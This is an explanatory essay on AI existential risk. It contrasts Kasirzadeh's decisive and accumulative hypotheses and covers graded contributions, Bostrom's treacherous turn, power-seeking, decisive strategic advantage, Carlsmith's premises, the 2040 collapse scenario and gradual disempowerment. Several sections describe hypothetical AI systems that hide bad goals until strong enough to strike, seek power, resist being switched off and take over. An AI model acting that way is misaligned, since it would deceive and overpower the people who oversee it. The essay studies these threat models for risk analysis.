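# Decisive versus accumulative accounts of existential risk from AI

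## What do the two accounts claim, and what would make a developer's contribution graded?

An existential risk is a risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers who think artificial intelligence poses such a risk have mostly pictured a single abrupt event in which a machine far more capable than people permanently escapes their control. Newer work describes a slower route, in which many lesser harms, such as misuse, weakened institutions and a gradual loss of human influence, build up until society cannot recover. Which account is right matters to AI developers because it affects whether releasing one more model makes things a little worse, or changes nothing unless that model triggers the catastrophe.

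### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Later writers still adapt the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called a risk existential if the bad result would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail" what that life could become. The second condition matters because people could survive a catastrophe and the loss could still be comparable to extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves lists such futures in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again, or a totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently.

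For AI in particular, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints, which can overlap: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never rebuild, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over where civilisation goes. The third could happen even if the population remained large and prosperous. They also insist that an argument for existential risk must explain why recovery would be permanently impossible, as well as show that AI could do terrible damage.

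"Drastic" is a matter of degree. Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that costs humanity a large fraction of the expected value of its future. She notes that "a large fraction" is vague, since a cut-off of either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. The definition is therefore binary only because someone has set a cut-off on a scale of possible losses. A developer whose product makes a bad future slightly worse may do real harm to the people living in it without changing whether an existential catastrophe has occurred.

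### Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the two accounts "decisive" and "accumulative" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which *Philosophical Studies* published in 2025.

Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or irreversibly reduce its potential. In the usual scenario, a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, takes over while pursuing its own goal. She finds the clearest statement of this view in the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a set of events that add up to something bad.

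Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up over time and wear down society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Eventually, an event that a more resilient society would have survived triggers an irreversible collapse. She illustrates this with an imagined world of 2040 in which cyberattacks black out three continents.

She contrasts the two hypotheses on three points:

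- **The source of the disturbance.** On the decisive hypothesis it is one superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis it is many AI systems, each of which causes local trouble.
- **How the disturbance spreads.** A superintelligence reaches into practically every part of society and so can disrupt all of them quickly. Ordinary AI systems each affect a cluster of connected institutions, such as financial markets or elections, and the trouble passes from one cluster to another along particular links.
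- **How the catastrophe develops.** The decisive route accelerates in one direction from the start, because each gain in the system's power makes the next gain easier and outside intervention harder. On the accumulative route, disruptions interact and amplify one another while society slowly loses its ability to correct itself.

A person can accept both hypotheses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists takeover by a misaligned system, accumulative catastrophe and a gradual takeover by obedient systems as separate, credible dangers. The last is close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation. Gradual disempowerment counts here as a form of the accumulative account, although it need not end in a collapse.

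Kasirzadeh distinguishes the two accounts by their causal pathways. She observes that people use "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. She works with causes and leaves the probabilistic senses for separate study. That is sensible, but it means we cannot tell from her three points how much one company's next model matters.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

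It is tempting to reason that an abrupt catastrophe must have one culprit, and that a slow one must have as many culprits as contributors, each with a small share. This runs three questions together:

1. Is the catastrophe abrupt or slow?
2. How does the outcome depend on everyone's contributions taken together?
3. How much does one developer's increment change the probability of the catastrophe?

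An increment here is whatever one developer's further model, release or gain in capability adds to the total.

The two accounts are named for how quickly catastrophe arrives, but "slow" and "abrupt" often describe different stages of the same scenario. Kasirzadeh compares collapse on the accumulative route to a glass that shatters suddenly under slowly increasing pressure. A sudden takeover could also follow years of steady technical progress. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that smooth growth in capability can outrun people's means of control just as a leap can. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, regard events and long-run patterns as different ways of examining risk, and they allow that accumulated effects may feed into a later catastrophe.

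Part of the disagreement is also about what "catastrophe" means. Ord's definition includes a decisive moment, while one of Greaves's candidate definitions requires only that the expected value of humanity's future, calculated from the objective chances at each of two dates, has fallen by a large enough fraction between them. The dates could be a day or a century apart, so both a coup and a slow decline can qualify.

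### Smooth, threshold and buffered outcomes

The question about totals is easiest to picture as a graph, with everyone's combined contribution on the horizontal axis and how bad the outcome is on the vertical axis. Three shapes of the curve matter.

The simplest curve is a smooth slope, like a heating bill, where every extra hour with the boiler on adds a little to what the household owes. Greenhouse gas emissions are roughly similar, and Kasirzadeh uses them as an analogy for accumulating harm from AI. If AI harms followed this curve, each increment would be graded, meaning that it would make the outcome somewhat worse.

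With a threshold, harm stays level as increments add up, then jumps. A lift with a weight limit runs normally as passengers get in, until one more person takes it over the limit and it won't move. Each increment either takes the total over the limit or leaves the outcome unchanged. A steep rise can also be continuous. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch an S-shaped curve on which harm climbs very fast over a short stretch without a break. From a distance this looks like a threshold, but each increment in the steep part still makes things somewhat worse, and by more than it would have earlier.

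Finally, a threshold can have a buffer, meaning slack that absorbs contributions up to some level without changing the outcome. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in a commentary that draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction, gives the example of banks' cash reserves. Banks held less and less cash over decades of deregulation, but the banking system could still withstand shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the failures that might have prompted stricter rules did not happen, and reserves kept shrinking. Shops' supply chains have buffers too. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) discusses how many people would have to change what they buy to use up that slack and probably cross the next threshold.

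The graph of a buffered threshold, like that of a plain one, is flat and then jumps, but the two can differ in whether one can tell how far away the jump is. A passenger who knows nothing about the load in a lift has to allow that the next person might be one too many, whereas a bank with full vaults has good reason to think that today's withdrawals are nowhere near the limit. Those withdrawals still use up slack, and a bank with little slack left can fail in a shock that it would once have survived.

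Slack can also recover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for including only feedback that makes matters worse and omitting the political opposition or conflict that one would expect to change their course. This criticism is slightly too strong for Kasirzadeh, whose diagram allows for local recoveries along a worsening trend, but a simple running total does leave out recovery. If societies repair the damage faster than AI causes it, ten years of contributions may use up no more slack than one.

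### Graded outcome and graded probability

The probability of an all-or-nothing outcome can be graded, so knowing that an outcome is all-or-nothing does not tell us how much one increment changes its probability. If someone loads one cartridge into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a person and pulls the trigger, the gun either fires or does not, and the chance that it fires is one in six. Loading a second cartridge before the spin raises that chance to two in six, though the possible outcomes are the same.

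Suppose two people each load one cartridge into a six-chamber revolver, and it fires when the trigger is pulled. An investigator could later identify which cartridge fired, and in that sense only one person contributed to the result. Before the trigger was pulled, nobody could have known which cartridge that would be, and each person had added the same one-in-six chance of a shot. Whether a contribution counts as graded can therefore depend on whether the question is about the result or the risk, so any such claim should specify which it means.

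Confusion over this may explain why nuclear weapons serve as an example of both kinds of risk. Vredenburgh offers nuclear war as a model of decisive risk: a few people control the weapons and could start the war deliberately. Kasirzadeh compares the steady build-up of warheads to accumulative risk, since each addition slightly raises the danger of a conflict. The two comparisons are compatible, because the war would be abrupt even if its probability had risen with each added warhead. Kasirzadeh also mentions climate change, which differs from both because each emission makes the outcome itself a little worse.

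Let p(x) be the probability of catastrophe when everyone's contributions add up to x. A developer who adds d changes that probability by p(x + d) − p(x). For example, the contributions might come in a hundred equal steps, with a hidden threshold for catastrophe somewhere among them.

- If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the hundred steps, each step adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe as judged at the outset, even though only one step can ever be the one that crosses the line.
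- If everyone knows that a buffer absorbs the first 60 steps, and the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the remaining 40, then the thirtieth step adds nothing and the seventieth adds two and a half points.

In both cases, the outcome stays flat and then jumps. The cases differ in how much people know about where the jump is. The numbers only illustrate the reasoning, because real AI development does not come in equal steps and nobody has a defensible distribution for where a threshold might lie.

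### What a developer means by "negligible"

Developers who argue that their share of the risk is too small to matter could mean several things, which the distinctions above help to tell apart.

Developers could mean that their model makes the outcome only slightly worse. That is coherent if harm increases gradually. If the outcome is all-or-nothing, their model cannot make it slightly worse, so they must mean something else.

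Perhaps they mean that their model barely changes the probability. This may well be true, but even a very small change could matter. Greaves notes that because the stakes are so large, a tiny reduction in the probability could plausibly have very high expected value. The same arithmetic applies to a tiny increase. How far one contributor among many should rely on this arithmetic is a question in the ethics of tiny contributions.

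On the most ambitious reading, the developer's model changes nothing. That requires either a buffer with room to spare or overdetermination, in which several causes would each have been enough, so removing one makes no difference. In the revolver example, overdetermination would mean adding a second gun, fully loaded, aimed at the same person and certain to go off. An extra cartridge in the first gun would then no longer affect whether that person is shot. A developer who expects rivals to build the same system anyway is treating those rivals as the second gun. Its marginal risk, the risk it adds given what everyone else is doing, would then be zero or close to it. To defend that claim, the developer would need evidence about its rivals, and in particular about whether they would go ahead if it held back.

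## How would a single decisive takeover happen?

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines how a decisive takeover might look to the people living through it. Driverless trucks and military drones cause some accidents at first, then fewer as their software improves, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A more general system then does well in every test, so its developers release it. Once it is strong enough to win, it strikes "without warning or provocation". Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, and warns that greater intelligence makes a dumb AI safer but a smart one more dangerous.

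A single decisive takeover would require a very capable AI system with goals that conflict with ours, a reason to seek power, and a large enough lead to overpower all opposition. People would also have to fail to fix the problem beforehand, and they would get no chance afterwards.

### Goals and the pursuit of power

Kasirzadeh notes that arguments of this kind often depend on two of Bostrom's theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals. For example, making a chess program better at chess doesn't change its goal from winning games to curing disease. If the thesis is true, we can't count on a superintelligence to work out what is good and then do it, but this is far from showing that its goals would be bad.

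The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2022 that the argument for AI risk relies on two different notions of intelligence. Orthogonality is plausible if intelligence is only skill in choosing means. But to outwit all of humanity, a machine would presumably need the general intelligence that people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A defender of Bostrom can reply that a machine might ask the question and not be moved by the answer, much as a con artist can understand a lecture on ethics and ignore it. This reply seems enough to keep open the possibility of a machine with general intelligence and bad goals, but the defender still has to give some reason to expect bad goals.

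Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give one answer in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts a huge collection of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody chooses the resulting goals or knows how to read them from the numbers. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. That selection produced a taste for sugar, which people now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners.

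Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill people, without hating them, to stop them from switching it off or to turn their bodies into paperclips.

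Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this argument is conditional. Extra resources may help a system achieve its objective, but whether it pursues them depends on the system and its constraints. A program that sorts a list and then stops has no use for extra resources. The worry applies mainly to systems that make long-range plans in pursuit of open-ended goals. Developers have a commercial reason to build such systems, because customers will pay more for an assistant that can run a project for months than for one that answers a single question.

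### A lead that nobody can match

People might stop a power-seeking machine with bad goals before it causes a catastrophe, but Bostrom argues that it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) defines this as enough superiority for one actor to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. This advantage might come from new weapons, defences that neutralise other countries' nuclear deterrents, or automated industry that produces far more than anyone else's.

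The usual explanation for such a lead is rapid self-improvement. If AI systems did most AI research, each improvement would make them better at finding the next one, and human researchers would no longer limit the pace of progress. Even a small lead could then grow very large.

Suppose that one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and that capability can be measured on a single scale. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. In general, a lead of L makes the leader's system 2^(L/T) times as capable, where T is the doubling time. This ratio grows only while the doubling time is getting shorter, so a constant doubling time, however short, keeps the leader the same multiple ahead.

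No such scale exists, but the example also helps explain why a takeover might be abrupt. The rival is still only three months behind and will soon reach the same level unless something prevents it, so a leader that intends to dominate has a reason to act quickly. Amadori and colleagues describe how the leader could use its advantage to shut down every other AI programme, by threat or force, and so make its position permanent.

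The other reason to expect an abrupt event is that a system with a decisive strategic advantage faces no opposition that could delay it for long, even if it gained that advantage through years of steady progress. By contrast, would-be conquerors usually meet rival armies, hostile alliances or subordinates who refuse to cooperate, and the struggle can last for years.

The leader in this scenario could also be a group of people. Amadori and colleagues distinguish those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence from those who expect its operators to keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. In a 2019 talk, Ord counted a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, so even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could cause a decisive catastrophe.

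### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers of superintelligence can't rely on learning from failure as engineers usually do. When early aeroplanes crashed, designers studied the wreckage and built better ones. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before an AI system is capable of killing everyone and the time after. Developers can run as many tests as they like before that point, but their methods have to work after it, on a system more capable than any they have tested. If the methods fail then, nobody will be left to improve them. Yudkowsky has called this the "first critical try".

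The prediction of a decisive takeover doesn't depend on knowing how it would happen. A beginner playing the world's best chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also takes the danger of a takeover seriously, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that developers must get the first critical try right, but thought they could learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. If weaker systems go wrong in the same ways as stronger ones, developers could have years of relevant practice before the critical try.

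The treacherous turn is a reason for pessimism, because good behaviour from a system that is too weak to win is little evidence of how it would behave if it could. Researchers could still learn useful things from systems that pose no threat, such as how training shapes goals.

### Carlsmith's premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the case for a takeover into separate premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021. He considers AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy. The premises all concern the period up to 2070, and he gave each one a probability, assuming the ones before it were true.

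1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that are still attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
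5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Yudkowsky's estimate of extinction risk is above 95%, according to a list that Amadori and colleagues reproduce.

The premises help show where such a large disagreement could come from. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's other figures but was certain that safe systems are much harder to build and that the power-seeking would grow out of control would arrive at about 32%. Getting above 95% this way requires at least 95% confidence in every premise. Yudkowsky and Soares are that confident about most of the argument, whereas Carlsmith thinks several steps could easily fail.

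Carlsmith's premises also leave out much of what distinguishes the decisive account. They allow humanity to be disempowered by many systems together, and over years. A trillion dollars of damage would be a very clear warning, and Carlsmith gives better-than-even odds that the problem would stop short of disempowering everyone. Bostrom's scenario has no such warning. A person could therefore accept Carlsmith's whole argument and still doubt that the catastrophe would be a single abrupt event.

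### Would one system get that far ahead?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a sceptical review of Bostrom's book, separates the claim that superintelligence is likely to arrive from the claim that a superintelligent agent would then be likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. Competing developers hire one another's staff, read the same research and buy similar chips, which tends to keep their capabilities similar.

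Physical limits might also slow the leader down. An AI doing research, however clever, may have to wait for computing power, electricity or experimental results. People who expect a runaway lead reply that AI could ease these shortages, for instance by speeding up the design and production of better chips. This reply is more convincing for design than for production, because factories and power stations take years to build. A leader that had to wait for them would give its rivals time to catch up and governments time to react. The reply would be stronger if better software alone could produce most of the gains, since a developer can install new software on the chips it already has.

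Amadori and colleagues use "replacement doctrine" for a group of views on which AI takes over much of the work people do now but never gives one actor the military means to prevail over all the others. On these views, separate states remain and no decisive takeover happens.

Defenders of the decisive account can answer that a balance of power among machines might not protect people. Suppose three superintelligent systems were about equally strong and none of them shared human goals. Each could stop the others from taking everything, but people would have no say in the outcome, and the systems might even divide the world between them. This is a good reason not to treat competition in itself as a safeguard. But this answer departs from the original account, because the catastrophe no longer comes from one system that nobody can match. And if people kept control of even one of the three, the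 balance might still protect them.

Another objection is that humanity could lose to a machine without dying out. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people live in many places and very different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone. They want a separate argument for each step from the first failure to the final outcome, and warn against treating a machine's brilliance at intellectual tasks as evidence for the whole sequence.

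It is fair to ask why the survivors couldn't recover, but this is easier to explain for a takeover than for an accident. Survivors of an earthquake can rebuild because the earthquake is over. After a takeover, the system that carried it out would still be there, and it might still have the same reasons to keep people from regaining power. The decisive account also doesn't require everyone to die, since a permanent loss of control would be enough.

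### What Ord means by "decisive"

Kasirzadeh takes Ord's phrase "a single decisive event" to mean a sudden event. Her source is his chapter in a 2020 United Nations report, where he adds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point where we failed.

A decisive moment need not be dramatic. A ship slowly burning its fuel will at some point have too little left to reach any port. That moment settles what happens to the ship, though it may sail on for days and nobody aboard may notice.

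Ord's book supports this reading. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by Convergence Analysis, collects several relevant passages from it. Ord writes that people alive now might lock in a climate disaster that arrives much later, and that the existential catastrophe could still count as happening in our time. His estimates of the risks over the next hundred years include a catastrophe with delayed effects if its "point of no return" comes within that period. He would even count an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress, which might not look like a disaster at all. "Decisive" in his remark therefore means that the event settles humanity's fate, and Kasirzadeh reads too much into the word when she takes it to mean sudden.

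Kasirzadeh is right, however, that Ord expects a catastrophe from AI to be sudden. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord contrasts nuclear war, which a handful of powerful actors could start, with climate change, a gradual process to which everyone contributes a little. Kasirzadeh quotes this contrast in a footnote and comments that nobody has made the point about existential risks from AI. But in his next paragraph Ord writes that emerging threats promise to be "more like nuclear weapons than like climate change", and names biotechnology and AI as the two that most concern him. He expects sudden breakthroughs, precipitous catastrophes and a small number of actors. This is a forecast about particular technologies, and it could be wrong without changing what he means by an existential catastrophe.

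The collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis would probably qualify as decisive in Ord's sense, because it includes a triggering event after which society can't recover. A smoother decline might not qualify. If humanity's chance of recovering fell by one percentage point a year for a century, until none was left, no single year would have been decisive, and it would be arbitrary to pick the year in which the chance dropped below half.

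## How could many smaller harms end in an unrecoverable collapse?

Kasirzadeh explains the accumulative route to catastrophe using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a connected whole affect one another. Other researchers have used it to trace how shocks spread through financial markets and how the climate might reach tipping points. She applies it to global society, including its people, organisations and AI systems, and concentrates on the economic, political and military parts.

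### From a small fault to a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh describes four stages. The process begins with a disturbance, such as a bug in an AI model. The disturbance then spreads through a network, perhaps because other programs rely on that model's output. Next, its effects compound or cascade, so the damage becomes much larger than the original fault. Finally, society reaches a critical threshold and changes abruptly from one state to another.

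A simplified power grid shows how these stages fit together. Suppose three lines share a city's supply equally, and each can carry 100 units. If the city uses 180 units, each line carries 60. When a storm knocks out one line, the other two carry 90 each and the lights stay on. Over the years demand grows to 210 units, so each line carries 70, still well below its limit. When a similar storm knocks out one line, the other two have to carry 105 each. Both fail, and the city goes dark. The city became vulnerable when demand passed 200 units, but checking that the lights were on would not have revealed this.

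Kasirzadeh expects AI systems to amplify problems in two ways. In an error cascade, one system's mistake becomes another system's input, and the error grows as more systems build on it. In a feedback loop, a problem's effects make the original problem worse with each cycle. For example, if an AI system wrongly rated a town's businesses as bad risks, lenders might withdraw, and the bankruptcies that followed would seem to confirm the rating.

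A feedback loop doesn't have to run out of control. Suppose each round causes r times as much harm as the round before. If r is less than 1, the total harm is 1/(1 − r) times the initial harm, which is twice the initial harm when r is 0.5 and ten times when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total never stops growing. Kasirzadeh thinks that society becomes less able to correct itself as harms build up, which in this example means that r slowly rises. Her argument therefore depends on how strong the feedback loops are as well as on whether they exist, and she doesn't estimate their strength.

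### The economy, politics and the military

In the economy, AI could take over routine office work and reduce the number of middle-skilled service jobs. People who already had the money to adapt would get most of the benefits, which would help them pull further ahead. Investors would also leave more trading and risk assessment to automated systems, so a mistake in one firm's software could quickly affect other firms.

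In politics, misinformation and personalised advertising could gradually manipulate public opinion. Kasirzadeh also describes a cycle in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with even more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. In practice, however, resistance sometimes succeeds, which is part of Jedlička's criticism of gradual scenarios.

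She discusses the military more briefly. Armed forces adopt AI for defence and intelligence, which changes the balance of power between countries, and the new balance influences what technology those countries develop next.

Trouble in any of these areas can spread to the others. For example, a government that feared a rival's military AI might subsidise its own AI companies and exempt them from regulation. This could speed up job losses and give propagandists better tools.

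### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh combines these dangers in a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when people use AI assistants and internet-connected devices for almost everything.

Deepfakes and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible. AI assistants adapt their manipulation to each person's responses, and anyone they have manipulated once is easier to manipulate again. Criminals break into smart fridges and mirrors to steal people's identities, and attackers use networks of hacked devices against national power grids. Private laboratories with very little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies as well as dictatorships,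 and people censor themselves because someone might be watching. AI systems single out some people for discriminatory scrutiny, and those people have little chance to find out why or to object.

In one scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Few of the new jobs people had hoped for have appeared, because AI systems maintain and develop themselves. Governments have failed to introduce an adequate universal basic income, partly because companies resisted the taxes that would have paid for it. The richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into a US-led bloc and a China-centred one, which have separate technology and financial systems and wage economic warfare daily.

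Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, financial markets collapse, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people so distrustful that it is hard to restore order. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

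In the scenario, society loses its resilience over many years and then collapses soon after the attack. This gradual decline also helps to cause the attack, which is the culmination of years of increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks. AI developers could therefore contribute to society's weakness, to the attack, or to both.

Elsewhere in her paper, Kasirzadeh writes that even "a modest perturbation" could cause a fragile society to collapse. An attack that blacks out three continents is far from modest and would be a disaster for any society. The scenario therefore supports her hypothesis only if a healthier society could survive the same attack, which is plausible. If people trusted official announcements and governments cooperated, engineers might restore enough power to prevent the riots and wars. In the 2040 scenario, distrust and rivalry hinder repairs, so the earlier harms make a real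 difference to the outcome.

According to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, the trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. In the scenario that illustrates it, recovery is "extremely challenging" and an irreversible collapse is only a serious possibility. Kasirzadeh doesn't describe how the survivors would fail to recover.

### How a weakness can stay hidden

Vredenburgh regards financial crises as the standard example of accumulative risk. Many connected banks gradually become more fragile, without anyone noticing or correcting the problem, and then a shock exposes all their weaknesses together. This can happen without one powerful bank manipulating the world economy.

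As their cash reserves shrink, banks cover shortfalls by borrowing from one another, which makes the system look safer than it is. When a shock hits many banks at once, they all need to borrow and none can afford to lend. A large failure then spreads through the same connections that had prevented small ones.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggested that a serious accident might persuade the public to support a ban on dangerous AI, much as accidents at nuclear power stations turned people against nuclear power. Vredenburgh finds this less convincing for some accumulative risks, because the system may withstand every shock until it is already close to collapse. After the 2008 crisis, central banks relied more on stress tests, which check whether banks could still meet their obligations after a sudden shock. She would like similar tests of society's vulnerability to AI,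 but researchers still have to develop them.

The parallel with banks helps explain how a system can weaken without visible failures, but it doesn't fit the 2040 scenario very well. Few people notice when banks hold slightly less cash, but they would certainly notice if 40% of jobs disappeared and criminals took control of their fridges. Voters and governments would then have many reasons to act before the blackouts.

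*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives an example involving automated systems. On 6 May 2010, after firms had spent years automating their trading, the main US share indices crashed within minutes, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. Investigators found that one very large sell order started the fall and that high-frequency trading algorithms then added to the selling.

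Chin uses this "Flash Crash" as a precedent for a gradual loss of control. It shows that slow changes can make a sudden failure possible, and that many programs reacting to one another can cause that failure. But share prices rebounded within half an hour, so it is not a precedent for an unrecoverable collapse. The 2008 crisis did far more lasting damage, but governments and central banks could rescue the banks from outside the banking system, whereas a collapse of the whole of global society would leave nobody outside it to help.

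### Could anyone predict the collapse?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, because it may be impossible to track thousands of small disruptions, let alone predict how they will combine. She replies that this complexity is an advantage, because AI interacts with society in complicated ways that the paperclip story leaves out. Once researchers recognise those interactions, they can monitor how harms compound and look for early signs that society is approaching a threshold. She also recommends computer simulations.

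This is a good argument for doing the research, but it doesn't show that the research would succeed. A realistic model can still be impossible to use if nobody knows what numbers to put into it. Kasirzadeh leaves finding the thresholds to later work. She also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which early warning signs to look for, or how to calculate the combined effect of many small risks. She suggests testing models against historical data, but no modern global society has ever collapsed.

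In the meantime, it is hard to know what would count as evidence against the hypothesis. Ten years without a disaster could mean that society was coping well with AI, or that it was using up its reserves as the banks did. A stress test could help distinguish these possibilities. If a simulated blackout showed that hospitals could keep working longer than five years earlier, that would suggest at least one part of society was becoming more resilient.

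### Would the collapse be permanent?

Another objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected than ours. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world, and a collapse that began in one region or industry could spread the same way.

This is a good reason to think a modern collapse could be larger than any in the past, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Global connections spread COVID-19, but they also helped people respond to it. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks, and the first vaccines were in use within about a year. A severe collapse would also break many of the connections that had spread it. If international trade stopped, for example, a bank failure on one continent could no longer ruin farmers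 on another.

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined what might happen to the survivors of a collapse. She defined collapse as the simultaneous, near-total failure of the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power and effective government, for more than six months. She thought it very unlikely that humanity would die out as a direct result, even if a catastrophe killed 90% of people, badly damaged infrastructure and severely disrupted the climate. Survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to grow or catch their own food. Her best guess was that the population would have to fall to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

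Part of her reasoning is that scattered groups would face different dangers at different times. Suppose 8 million survivors lived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance of all 800 dying out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors instead lived in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same pessimistic 99% chance, the chance of all of them dying out would be 45%. Rodriguez notes that the true risk would be higher if the same dangers threatened many groups together.

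Humanity could survive and still never rebuild an advanced civilisation. In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez put the chance of regaining today's level of technology at 97% to 99.99%. She guessed that this would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in a pessimistic case. She based these odds on the chance that a natural disaster would wipe out humanity before it recovered, using a risk of 1 in 870,000 per year.

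These odds depend on Rodriguez's judgement that survivors would industrialise again if they had enough time. That judgement is uncertain because there has been only one industrial revolution, and historians disagree about how lucky it was. Survivors would have fewer easily accessible natural resources than people had the first time, but they would also have books, tools and scrap metal. When she published the draft, Rodriguez warned that parts of it were probably wrong and that she had become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming much harder for a very long time. Her figures are weak evidence that recovery is nearly certain, but a good reason not to assume it is impossible.

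Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, p, from the probability, Q, that humanity would avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment if one happened. The probability of an existential outcome by this route is p(1 − Q). If p were 20%, this would be 0.6% with a Q of 97%, and 10% with a Q of 50%. Kasirzadeh's four stages are mostly about p, because they explain how small harms could lead to a very large catastrophe. Her reply about global connections gives little reason to think that Q is low.

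Sienicki and Sienicki count a recovery as sufficient if survivors regain the capacities they need for a viable future, even with institutions and technologies different from those they lost. They also point out that a society's failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that it never will.

Kasirzadeh concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. But the decisive account explains much more clearly why a catastrophe would be permanent. After a takeover, a superintelligence could keep stopping people from regaining power. In the 2040 scenario, by contrast, the blackouts would shut down many of the AI systems that had caused the trouble, unless those systems had their own electricity supply.

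A defender of the accumulative account could look for a cause that outlasts the collapse. Engineered pathogens don't need a power grid, and they might spread between groups of survivors, so the groups' chances of survival would no longer be independent. Or a government might keep enough computers running to make its surveillance and rule permanent. Rodriguez didn't estimate the risk of such an unrecoverable dystopia. The 2040 scenario includes both AI-designed pathogens and mass surveillance, so Kasirzadeh could develop either into an argument for permanence. However, a permanent loss of human influence might not require a collapse.

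## How could people lose control gradually without any collapse?

A society could permanently lose control of its future while its hospitals, shops and power stations kept working. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary competition could cause this as AI gets better at the work people do now. In their account, companies and governments hand AI one task after another, often for sensible reasons, until people have little influence over what happens to them. This could happen without a superintelligence seizing power or a triggering event like the blackouts in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario.

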